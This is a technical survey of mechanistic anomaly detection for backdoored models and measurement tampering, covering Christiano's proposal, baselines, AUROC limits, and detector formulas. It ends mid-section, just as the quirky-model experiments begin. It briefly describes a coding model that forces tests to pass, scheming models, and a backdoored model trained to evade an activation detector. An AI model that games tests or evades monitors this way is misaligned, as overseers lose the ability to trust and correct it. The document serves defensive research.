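# Detecting backdoors and tampered measurements from hidden activations, compared with output-based baselines

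## What the detectors must find and what they are compared with

Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors a neural network for outputs that it seems to have produced by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted inputs. A detector flags these outputs even if they look acceptable. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed the method in 2022. Other groups have since tried simple versions on language models and image classifiers.

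The standard illustration is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts what they will show over the next hour. One day the model predicts a picture of the diamond in its usual place, because nobody will touch it. On another day it predicts the same picture, because a robber will take the diamond and rig the cameras to keep showing it. Both predictions are correct, so an overseer who compares them with the footage finds no error on either day.

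Any difference in the model between the two days is in the computation that led to the prediction. To get the second picture right, the model presumably had to represent the robber and the rigged cameras at some point. A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes in its inner layers while processing an input. Most detectors compare the activations on a new input with those on a trusted set, which contains inputs on which people know, or assume, that the model behaves normally. For the vault, the trusted set might contain days when guards in the room saw that nobody went near the cameras.

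*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the robber's trick in general form. Measurement tampering makes several measurements indicate a good outcome that did not happen. For instance, a coding model that is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests may force the tests to pass instead of writing a program that works. When all the measurements look good, the case is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

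A similar puzzle arises with a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a trigger, such as a specific phrase or a small pattern of pixels. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane". The classifier may have responded to the features of an airplane, or to a checkerboard patch that an attacker taught it to associate with that answer.

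### Christiano's proposal

Christiano set out the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model holds but that does not appear in its answers.

The procedure starts with trusted cases, which have no tampering. On these cases, the model keeps predicting a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, views from different camera angles are consistent, and the diamond stays the same from one moment to the next. Something about the model's weights and inputs must explain this pattern. Christiano calls this a mechanistic explanation, and he treats the one that holds on the trusted cases as the "normal" reason for the prediction. When the model predicts a diamond on camera for a new input, the detector tests whether the normal reason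 still explains the prediction.

Suppose the cameras normally show a diamond because they pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer applies. Christiano argues that it would not apply even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because they withstand small disturbances, whereas in the robbery a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

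Let *f* be the model combined with some property of its output (say, whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe), let *D* be the trusted data, and let E[*f*] be the average of *f* over *D*. For a new input *x*\*, the question is how much of the deviation *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the normal reasons and how much from new ones. Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs, but a model can handle a strange input in its normal way or an innocuous one abnormally. Xu also said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the anomaly is in the kind of reasoning the system performs, because the overseers cannot measure what has gone wrong in its behaviour.

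An explanation usually combines many reasons, and tampering may be one of them, because even carefully collected trusted data can leave a small probability of it. Christiano therefore suggests a conservative rule. It sets a number ε larger than the total probability of tampering in the trusted data. It then treats a new prediction as abnormal if any subset of the reasons explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data but fails to explain the prediction. For example, if honest reasons account for 99.9% of the trusted behaviour, tampering accounts for 0.1%, and ε is 0.2%, the honest reasons alone exceed the required 99.8%. They do not explain a prediction that depends on tampering, so the rule flags it. The rule also flags a harmless prediction that depends on an equally rare honest reason.

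Christiano regards another kind of false alarm as more serious. If the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, a clever defence that stops a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, so the detector may flag it just as it would flag a rigged camera. He sketches a remedy that uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both readings, whoever kept it safe. A robber who rigs both sensors causes each reading separately, so the diamond's safety no longer explains why they agree.

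All of this depends on a usable definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have in 2022. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post giving one ARC researcher's personal view, reports that nobody has yet turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that ARC's work on it is mostly on hold. The experiments on real networks therefore test simpler substitutes for Christiano's procedure.

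### The working definition of the task

Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels-Koch (2024), in a post of research proposals on the forum LessWrong, define the task in a way that does without a theory of reasons. It has three components:

- a function *f*, in practice a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which *f* behaves normally by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector must sort into normal and anomalous.

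Whoever builds the detector has access to *f* and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have an unlabeled sample of untrusted inputs. With labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

This definition relies on the term "anomalous mechanism", for which Jenner and colleagues acknowledge there is "no generally accepted formal definition". They say that finding one is arguably the largest part of the problem, and hope that an agreed collection of example problems can serve in its place. Keenan and colleagues' more recent set-up specifies more precisely what the defender has and knows. The defender receives the trained weights and a trusted set, knows nothing about how the model was trained, and must decide whether an output comes from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set. This set-up also leaves "mechanism" as an intuitive notion.

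Experimenters plant the trigger or generate the tampered case themselves, so they know which inputs to label anomalous. Christiano recommended backdoors as a test problem because two different mechanisms drive the model's behaviour and it is easy to tell whether a method has worked. The detector receives the input that sets the backdoor off and only has to recognise it. Christiano distinguished this from the harder task of finding out whether a model contains a backdoor at all. Keenan and colleagues add that researchers cannot reliably obtain models that deceive people of their own accord, and that backdoored models are a reproducible substitute.

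It is unclear how well backdoored models stand in for scheming ones. Jenner and colleagues note that a backdoored model was explicitly trained to behave badly, whereas the main worry about a scheming model is that it would behave badly without such training. A detector that catches backdoored models may therefore miss scheming ones.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists mechanistic anomaly detection among the ways to monitor a system while it is running. According to the survey, progress depends mainly on better methods for splitting a network into parts, because researchers must be confident about what counts as a single mechanism. Most existing detectors skip that step. They rely instead on the assumption, stated by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky"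 Language Models*, that anomalous examples make the network behave in ways that are statistical outliers compared with its normal behaviour.

That assumption can fail in two ways. A different mechanism may produce activations that look ordinary, and Keenan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers caused this deliberately. The normal mechanism may also produce unusual activations because the input is harder or less familiar than anything in the trusted set.

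The second failure is a constant risk because trusted sets tend to be narrow. People can often vouch only for easy cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector only to easy questions that the model had answered in its normal way, then tested whether it could distinguish normal from anomalous answers to hard questions. Roger and colleagues likewise draw their trusted set from the easy part of the data, where every measurement matches the truth. Real positives among the harder cases fall outside this set, as fake positives do, so a detector that reacts only to unfamiliarity will flag both.

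### Online and offline detection

Detectors also differ in how much data they may use. An online detector evaluates each input as it arrives, using only trusted data. An offline detector may also use the whole unlabelled test batch, so it can look for clusters of unusual inputs that would be missed if each input were examined alone.

According to Johnston and colleagues, offline detection suits situations where some failures are tolerable and people can collect abnormal cases as they arise, improve the detector, and make the behaviour rarer over time. Online detection suits high-stakes situations, where the detector has to catch the behaviour the first time it occurs.

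Offline detection should often, but not always, be easier. *Mad research update*, a 2024 progress report from the research group EleutherAI, explains when. If a model has only a few abnormal ways of working, the batch will contain many examples of each, and they will stand out together. If it has more abnormal ways of working than the batch has abnormal cases, each case may be the only one of its kind, and the batch is of little help.

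The data available to an "offline" detector varies between reports. In the first progress report, the detector had both the trusted set and the test set, labelled as such. The follow-up, EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, describes the offline score as having access to easy normal and easy abnormal examples during training. Roger and colleagues use neither "online" nor "offline". They train their detectors on a large untrusted set that includes the measurements but not the truth, then evaluate them on a separate validation set. These detectors have more information than an online detector, but they are not given the evaluation cases in advance. A comparison between a detector and a baseline is fair only if both had the same access to data.

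### Three meanings of "baseline"

A high score shows only that a detector can separate the two groups of cases. Testing whether the activations contributed anything requires a baseline that doesn't use them. Papers in this area use "baseline" to mean three different things.

An output-based baseline uses only the model's answers or their probabilities, including how these change when the input is altered. In image classification, STRIP perturbs the picture and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become. TeCo applies various corruptions to the picture and checks whether the model is much more robust to some than to others. For text, Johnston and colleagues repeated a question after inserting a suggested answer and measured how much the model's answer changed. For measurement tampering, Roger and colleagues train a model to predict the measurements and use its confidence that all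 of them will be good. The hope is that the model is more confident when there is no tampering.

An input-based baseline uses only the text or image. Early experiments on "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to answer correctly for a character named Alice and by a faulty rule for one named Bob, show why this baseline matters. EleutherAI points out in its first progress report that a detector can reach perfect accuracy on that task by picking up which name is in the prompt. A search for the word "Bob" would do as well, and no detector that reads activations could beat it. Activations carry a great deal of information about the input, so a detector may appear to have found an abnormal process when it has only picked up a word. Johnston and colleagues suspected this, so they replaced the two names with sixteen of each kind and used different names in the trusted and test sets. Detection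 became harder on most of their datasets.

One of Roger and colleagues' baselines is harder to categorize. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on only the trusted set to predict from the text whether all the measurements will be good, then apply it to the untrusted cases. This new text classifier does not read the activations of the model that learned to predict tampered measurements, so it can serve the same purpose as an input-based baseline.

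The third kind of baseline is a simpler score on the same activations, such as the distance of an input's activations from the trusted average. EleutherAI used baselines of this kind in 2024 and reported that its new methods did not consistently beat "non-mechanistic baselines which look only at activations". The new methods used attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of how much the output would change if an internal component were replaced. The result is disappointing for attribution patching, but it is not evidence about whether using a model's internals improves detection, because both the new methods and the baselines used them.

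Only a comparison with output-based and input-based baselines can show whether access to the activations improves detection. The relevant figure is the margin, which is the detector's score minus the baseline's score on the same task and metric. If a detector scores 0.95 and an output-based baseline scores 0.93, the margin is 0.02, and a user might reasonably decide that access to the activations is not worth the trouble. If the baseline scores 0.55, the same detector has a margin of 0.40. The margin also depends on how much effort went into the baseline, so a large margin over a poorly built baseline is weak evidence that the activations help.

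### What an AUROC tells and what it hides

Most of the studies report their results as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Suppose a detector gives two anomalous cases the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal cases the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an anomalous case with a normal one, and the anomalous case has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

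Roger and colleagues define their version the other way round, as the probability that a real positive scores higher than a fake one. The meaning is the same because their score measures how genuine a case looks. They compute this probability only on cases where all the measurements are good, since no detector is needed when a measurement fails.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank normal cases as more anomalous than the anomalous ones. On stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor, Roger and colleagues found values well below 0.5 for probes (small classifiers that read activations) fitted to the trusted set. They infer that some feature separating real from fake positives runs opposite to what a probe naturally learns from the trusted cases. Reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.3 would turn it into 0.7, but the defender would need labelled anomalies to know that the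 score needs reversing, and has none. A value of 0.3 therefore counts as a failure, even though the score contains information.

Averages can hide such reversals. The rephrasing score of Johnston and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.506 on one language model, close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.426 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in and 0.591 on modular addition.

The AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. But using a detector requires choosing a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can then behave very differently. Suppose one detector ranks 90% of anomalies above every normal case and cannot tell the other 10% from normal cases at all, while a second ranks every anomaly above 95% of normal cases and below the other 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. With a threshold that allows no false alarms, the first catches 90% of the anomalies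 and the second catches none.

Nor does the AUROC depend on how common anomalies are, whereas the usefulness of an alarm depends on it heavily. Take a detector with a threshold at which it catches 90% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, then 100,000 inputs contain 100 anomalies, of which it catches 90. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Of 5,085 alarms, 90 are real, or just under 2%. The same detector looks quite different when anomalies are common:

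| Anomalies per 1,000 inputs | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 50 | 1.8% |

Test sets tend to resemble the top of this table. Roger and colleagues made 40% of the validation cases for their diamond task fake positives because those cases matter most for the metric, though they do not expect them to be common in reality. This is a sensible way to measure AUROC precisely. But if only one case in 1,000 were tampered with, an overseer using a detector whose AUROC might well be above 0.95 would have to investigate about 55 false alarms for every tampered case it caught.

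## How each detector and baseline computes its score

An AUROC can only be computed from a score for every input. Most detectors that use activations produce this score in five steps:

1. Choose one or more layers of the network and a position in the text.
2. Run the trusted inputs through the model and record a list of numbers, called features, for each one.
3. Fit a description of what these features normally look like.
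4. Extract the same features from each new input and measure how far they depart from the description.
5. Combine the results from different layers.

The simplest features are the activations themselves.

### Layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of activations for each token. Each layer adds to these vectors, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Johnston and colleagues took most of their activations from the residual stream, but they also tried the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

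The position matters because, in these models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. Keenan and colleagues used the last token's vectors at eight of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for one detector. They trained one of their backdoored models to evade it. For image classifiers, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that researchers began with several layers and now mostly use the features just before the class scores.

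It is hard to predict which layer will work. EleutherAI plotted the activations of Mistral 7B on questions about city populations. In layer 1, the activations formed clusters unrelated to whether an input was normal or anomalous. In layer 16, normal and anomalous inputs separated along the direction of greatest variation, and the easy trusted questions separated from the harder test questions along the direction of second-greatest variation. A detector that measures total distance from the trusted set responds to both differences.

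### Mahalanobis distance

The most common description of normal activations consists of a mean and a covariance matrix. Let *h* be the activation vector for a new input, *μ* the average vector over the trusted set, and *Σ* the trusted covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

*d*(*h*) = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)]

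Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and trusted variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. But their Mahalanobis distances are 2/2 = 1 and 2/0.5 = 4, respectively, because a deviation of 2 is routine for the first feature and very unusual for the second.

Müller and Hein leave out the square root, so in their version the same points score 1 and 16. Squaring doesn't change how the inputs rank within a single layer, so that layer's AUROC stays the same, but it can change the ranking after scores from several layers are averaged.

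The distance also takes correlations into account. If two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, they normally rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a distance of about 1.0 and the point (1, −1) a distance of about 4.5, although both points are one standard deviation from the mean in each feature.

Johnston and colleagues compute one mean and one covariance matrix per layer. The usual version of this method for image classifiers computes a mean for each class and a covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. With only one overall mean, an image whose features lie halfway between those of cats and ships could look ordinary.

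#### Too few trusted examples

The formula uses the inverse of *Σ*, but *n* trusted examples vary in at most *n* − 1 directions, and if the activations have more dimensions than that, *Σ* has no inverse. For example, two points in a plane lie on a line. Their variance perpendicular to the line is zero, so any new point off the line would be infinitely far away.

A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so having slightly more examples than features is not enough to estimate it well. An estimate from a few thousand examples will make the activations seem to vary much less in some directions than they do, and normal inputs will get large distances just because they weren't in the trusted set.

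One remedy is to keep fewer dimensions. Johnston and colleagues tried a variant that measures distance only along the top principal components, the directions with the most variance. This fails if the anomaly lies in a discarded direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), who developed the *SPECTRE* defence against poisoned training data, found that the difference between clean and poisoned examples often lies in directions of low variance.

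Regularization keeps all the dimensions but stops any variance from getting too close to zero. The usual form, called shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix with one that has the same variance in every direction. With a weight of 0.05 on that second matrix, the variances of 4 and 0.25 in the example become about 3.91 and 0.34, and the distances of 1 and 4 become about 1.01 and 3.41. A deviation in a direction where the trusted data has no variance gives a large but finite distance. Keenan and colleagues set shrinkage to 0.05 for their Mahalanobis detectors and fitted them to 4,409 clean examples.

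#### Mahalanobis++

Mahalanobis++, a 2025 variant by Müller and Hein, divides every activation vector by its length before computing the mean, the covariance and the distance. This is meant to bring the data closer to the normal distribution that the Mahalanobis distance assumes. It hardly reduces the number of dimensions, so it does not make up for a shortage of examples.

In a high-dimensional cloud of that kind, vectors from one class should have nearly the same length. Müller and Hein found that in many image models the lengths vary widely and short vectors get low anomaly scores whether or not the image is unusual. This helps explain why a plain black image can pass as normal.

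The two versions were compared on 44 image models, using pictures unlike those the models had learned to classify. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, the plain distance wrongly accepted 42.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and the normalized distance 34.9%. Normalization did not help three of the models, two of which came from a training method that already produces vectors of similar length.

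Those tests involved unfamiliar images but no backdoors or tampering. Normalization also discards the length of the activation vector, so Mahalanobis++ could not detect a trigger that changed only that length.

### Local outlier factor

The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted data as a single cluster. If the data form several clusters, a point in the empty space between them may be close to the overall mean and so get a low score. The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, avoids this by comparing densities.

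For a new point, the method finds the *k* nearest trusted points and takes the average distance to them. The local density *ρ* is 1 divided by that average. The method computes the density around each neighbour in the same way, and the score is

LOF(*h*) = (average *ρ* of the *k* neighbours) / *ρ*(*h*)

Suppose a new point is 6 units from its neighbours on average, and those neighbours are 2 units from their own. The densities are 1/6 and 1/2, so the score is (1/2) / (1/6) = 3. In a sparser region, where the neighbours are also 6 units from their own neighbours, the score is 1, which is normal. The full definition also smooths the distances by treating the distance to a neighbour as at least that neighbour's distance to its own *k*-th nearest point.

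This score needs no covariance matrix, but Johnston and colleagues had to store the activations of the whole trusted set for every layer. Its standard form uses ordinary distance, so the features with the largest variances dominate. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) point out in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that in high dimensions all points are far apart, and an outlier may be about as far from its nearest neighbours as a typical point is.

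EleutherAI also tried an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that soon end up alone.

### Likelihood ratio

The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor work online, while the likelihood ratio is an offline score. To compute the likelihood ratio, Johnston and colleagues fit one Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the trusted activations and another to the test activations, each with its own mean and covariance matrix, and compare how probable an input is under each.

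Let *d* be the input's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean, and let *b* be its distance from the batch mean, measured with the batch's covariance matrix. After taking logarithms and dropping a constant that is the same for every input, the anomaly score is

½(*d*² − *b*²)

An input with *d* = 5 and *b* = 1 is far from the trusted data but typical of the batch, and it scores 12. An input with *d* = 5 and *b* = 5 is unusual in both and scores 0. The score is therefore high for anomalies that recur in the batch, including harmless inputs that are missing from the trusted set, such as hard questions.

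Johnston and colleagues had few examples relative to the number of dimensions, so they first projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted data vary at all. They also tried a Gaussian mixture model, which starts from the same two Gaussians. It assigns each test input partly to each Gaussian, refits both, and repeats until the Gaussians stop changing.

### Quantum entropy

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE for a defender who has a partly poisoned training set and no trusted data. The method scores the examples, removes the most suspicious ones and retrains the model. Its "quantum entropy" score takes account of directions in which the data vary more than clean data should.

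The calculation begins by whitening the activations:

*z* = *Σ*^(−1/2) (*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance of the clean data. After whitening, clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the ordinary length of *z* equals the Mahalanobis distance of *h*. Next comes the covariance matrix *C* of all the whitened data that need checking. Any direction in which *C* has a variance above 1 has excess variance. The score is

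*τ* = *z*ᵀ*Qz* / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp[*α*(*C* − *I*) / (‖*C*‖ − 1)]

Here *I* is the identity matrix, ‖*C*‖ is the largest variance in any direction, exp is the matrix exponential, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. *α* controls how strongly the score emphasizes directions with excess variance. At *α* = 0 all directions have equal weight, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As *α* goes to infinity, only the direction of greatest excess variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use *α* = 4 in all their experiments, which gives that direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with no excess.

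In the earlier example, whitening turns (2, 0) into (1, 0) and (0, 2) into (0, 4). Suppose many inputs in the test batch deviate along the first feature, so that the whitened batch has a variance of 5 there and 1 along the second feature. The scores are then:

| *α* | Score of (2, 0) | Score of (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 |

The point (0, 2) is much more anomalous than (2, 0) at *α* = 0, but less anomalous at *α* = 4, because (2, 0) deviates in the same direction as many other test inputs. The effect is weaker in high dimensions. If only one of 1,000 directions has excess variance and the rest have a variance of 1, *α* = 4 gives that direction about 5% of the total weight.

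Dong and colleagues, who devised this kind of scoring, explain that an intermediate *α* can catch two kinds of outliers. A group of outliers may all lean slightly in one direction without any of them being far from the mean. Others may each deviate in a different direction, so that only their distance from the mean distinguishes them. The scoring is named after quantum entropy, which measures how spread out the weights are. The weights solve an optimization problem that rewards putting weight on high-variance directions but also rewards higher quantum entropy.

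Hayase and colleagues tested the choice of *α* on image data. In one attack with 250 poisoned images and two triggers, 30 poisoned images survived the filter at *α* = 4, compared with 69 at *α* = 0 and 97 when only the top direction counted.

SPECTRE has to estimate the clean covariance from contaminated data, so it uses a statistical method that tolerates some poisoned examples. It first reduces the number of dimensions, because 5,000 images per class are too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 features. The version that Johnston and colleagues use, which EleutherAI credits to Erik Jenner, computes the mean and covariance from the trusted set instead.

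That makes a clean trusted set important. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) describes a constructed case in which whitening with an ordinary covariance estimate from contaminated data makes all directions equivalent, so the top direction matches the poisoned examples only by chance.

### Attribution features

Attribution features are meant to measure which parts of a model's computation affected its answer, whereas activations show only what the model computed. This brings attribution features closer to Christiano's idea of the reason for an output.

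Activation patching measures a component's effect directly by replacing its activation, running the rest of the network again and recording how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component, whereas attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects together.

Johnston and colleagues apply it to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Their questions have yes-or-no answers, so their output measure *m* is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) If a head has activation *a* and the replacement is *a*′, the estimated effect is

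(*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

For example, let *a* = (1, 3) and *a*′ = (2, 1), so the change is (1, −2). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimated effect is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, a shift towards "Yes". The effects for all the heads in a layer form a short vector. The detector then computes a Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor from these vectors, just as it would from activations.

Mean ablation replaces each head's activation with that head's average activation. Principal-component ablation sets the activation to its average value along the head's top ten principal components and leaves the rest unchanged. A simpler variant replaces nothing and records only the length of the gradient for each head.

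#### Probe shift

The probe-shift variant adds a linear probe trained to predict the model's answer from the activations at an intermediate layer. For a replacement in any layer before the probe, EleutherAI defines the feature as the estimated effect on the model's output minus the estimated effect on the probe's output. If replacing a head is estimated to change the model's output by −0.9 and the probe's by −0.7, the feature is −0.2.

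On trusted inputs, the probe and the model's answer may consistently depend on the same heads. An unusual difference would then suggest that the answer depends on something the probe misses. The later paper by Johnston and colleagues words the definition differently, describing the feature as an estimate of how much an intervention can reduce the probe's accuracy.

#### Errors in the estimate

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. It needs so few because it assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation.

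This assumption can fail badly for attention, as *AtP* (2024) explains. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives one of them 99.9%. Lowering that token's attention score by 10 would cut its share to about 4%. But a linear estimate puts the new share at 98.9%, because small changes in the score barely affect the share at the starting point. A component with a decisive influence on the answer can therefore get an estimated effect near zero.

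In tests on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error, and that a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another. Consistent errors should do less harm in anomaly detection than in research that needs the true effects, because they shift the estimates for trusted and new inputs alike. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects for curvature, which takes at least twice as many backward passes. Johnston and colleagues used the uncorrected estimate.

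### Autoencoder and flow features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, so an abnormal process activates features that the normal process does not.

EleutherAI used autoencoders trained on two layers of the base Llama 3.1 8B, before the model was fine-tuned to behave abnormally. One score counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set. The other is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features, so it only requires estimating one variance per feature.

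A normalizing flow is a network that learns to reversibly transform a complicated distribution into a simple one. EleutherAI's flow maps activations to independent values with mean 0 and variance 1. One anomaly score is how improbable a new input's transformed activations are under the simple distribution, and another is their Mahalanobis distance from the transformed trusted activations. The first score doesn't use the trusted set. It measures what is unusual for the base model, which may differ from what is unusual for the fine-tuned one.

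Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. They used its output directly as the anomaly score, so this detector doesn't need a trusted set either.

### Combining layers

EleutherAI usually computed a score for each layer and then combined the scores. For attribution features, it also tried joining the vectors from all layers into one before scoring. This lets the detector pick up unusual combinations across layers, but the added dimensions require more trusted examples. To combine activations with attribution features, EleutherAI joined the two sets of features or averaged their scores.

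The result tables contain three figures that are easy to confuse:

- the average of the AUROCs for the individual layers;
- the AUROC of the score that combines the layers;
- the AUROC of the best layer.

A detector's average AUROC across layers can differ greatly from the AUROC of its combined score. On the population questions, EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.635 across the layers of Mistral 7B, but its combined score had an AUROC of 1.000. The AUROC for the best layer is optimistic, because a defender without labelled anomalies cannot tell which layer is best.

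### Scores that use only outputs

The simplest output-based score uses the highest class probability. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, the anomaly score can be 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, uses all the probabilities. For three possible answers, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are about 0.67 and 0.95. On yes-or-no questions, the two scores always rank inputs in the same order, so they count as only one baseline.

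Müller and Hein's baselines include two other output scores, the largest logit and the "energy", which combines all the logits. Both contain information that the probabilities don't. For example, the logits (5, 3) and (2, 0) give the same probabilities, but their largest values are 5 and 2.

All of these scores rate an input as more anomalous when the model is less confident, which assumes that models are less confident on anomalies. A model with a well-learned backdoor may be very confident when the trigger appears, and the scores would then rank the anomalies as more normal than the normal inputs.

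For the rephrasing score, Johnston and colleagues inserted the answer "no" before repeating the question. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the shift is 0.25. With this wording, the shift towards "No" can't be larger than the starting probability of "Yes", so an answer that starts at 0.02 can't move much further.

The confidence and rephrasing scores also don't use the trusted set, so an activation detector may outperform them partly because it does. A fairer comparison would fit the output-based baseline to the trusted set too, for example by measuring how far an input's confidence and rephrasing shift are from their usual values on that set.

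### Access and computing cost

The methods differ in what the defender must be able to see and how much computation each new input takes:

| Score | Access to the model | Data | Work per new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, entropy | Output probabilities | None | One forward pass |
| Rephrasing shift | Output probabilities | None | One forward pass per version of the question |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | Trusted set | One forward pass and a small calculation per layer |
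| Local outlier factor | Activations | Trusted set, stored in full | One forward pass and a search through the trusted set |
| Likelihood ratio, quantum entropy | Activations | Trusted set and test batch | One forward pass, but no score until the batch is complete |
| Attribution by mean ablation | Activations and gradients | Trusted set | One forward and one backward pass |
| Probe shift | Activations and gradients | Trusted set, also used to train the probes | As for attribution, plus a backward pass per probe |
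| Autoencoder or flow | Activations | Usually a trusted set, plus data to train the extra network | One forward pass through the model and one through the extra network |

Mean ablation needs one forward pass fewer than general attribution patching because the replacement activations are computed in advance.

Scores that use only outputs require the least access to the model, but they can take more compute than activation-based scores. In the image experiments by Keenan and colleagues, STRIP took 100 forward passes per image and TeCo took 75, compared with one for a typical activation detector. On Gemma 2 2B, their activation-based baselines took about 0.1 seconds per input, while their own method, functional attribution, took about 12 seconds because it ran every input through 1,000 slightly altered copies of the model.

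## Experiments on models trained to answer as two kinds of character

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" language models to imitate a system that can answer a question correctly but sometimes gives a different answer. They assembled twelve sets of questions, with two possible answers to each question. For every question, they recorded the correct answer and the answer that a faulty rule produces. The models learned to give the correct answer for the character Alice and the faulty rule's answer for the character Bob.

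Bob's rules resemble mistakes that a person might make. To decide whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob checks whether its longitude is above zero, that is, east of Greenwich. This gives the right answer for Tokyo, but it puts New York in the south and Sydney in the north. In arithmetic, Bob's answers have a first digit that is one too high, so he accepts 24 + 35 = 69 and rejects 59. He also rejects 58, as Alice would, so he is not always wrong.

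| Task | What the model must judge | Bob's faulty rule | What makes a question hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition, squaring | Whether a stated result is correct | Is it the true result with the first digit raised by one? | Larger numbers |
| Population | Whether a city has more than 30,000 people | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | A smaller city |
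| Hemisphere | Whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | Is its longitude above zero? | A smaller city |
| Capitals | Whether a city is the capital of its region | Is it the region's most populous city? | A smaller city |
| Authors | Whether a person wrote a book | Is the first name right? | Fewer reader ratings |
| SciQ | Whether an answer to a science question is correct, given a passage | Does the answer appear in the passage? | Other language models do badly on it |
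| Sentiment | Whether a review is positive | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? | Other language models do badly on it |
| NLI (natural language inference) | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Does the second sentence contain a negation, such as "not"? | Other language models do badly on it |

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each task separately, producing 96 quirky models. They trained only a small set of added weights, to disturb each model's existing knowledge as little as possible.

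### The early result

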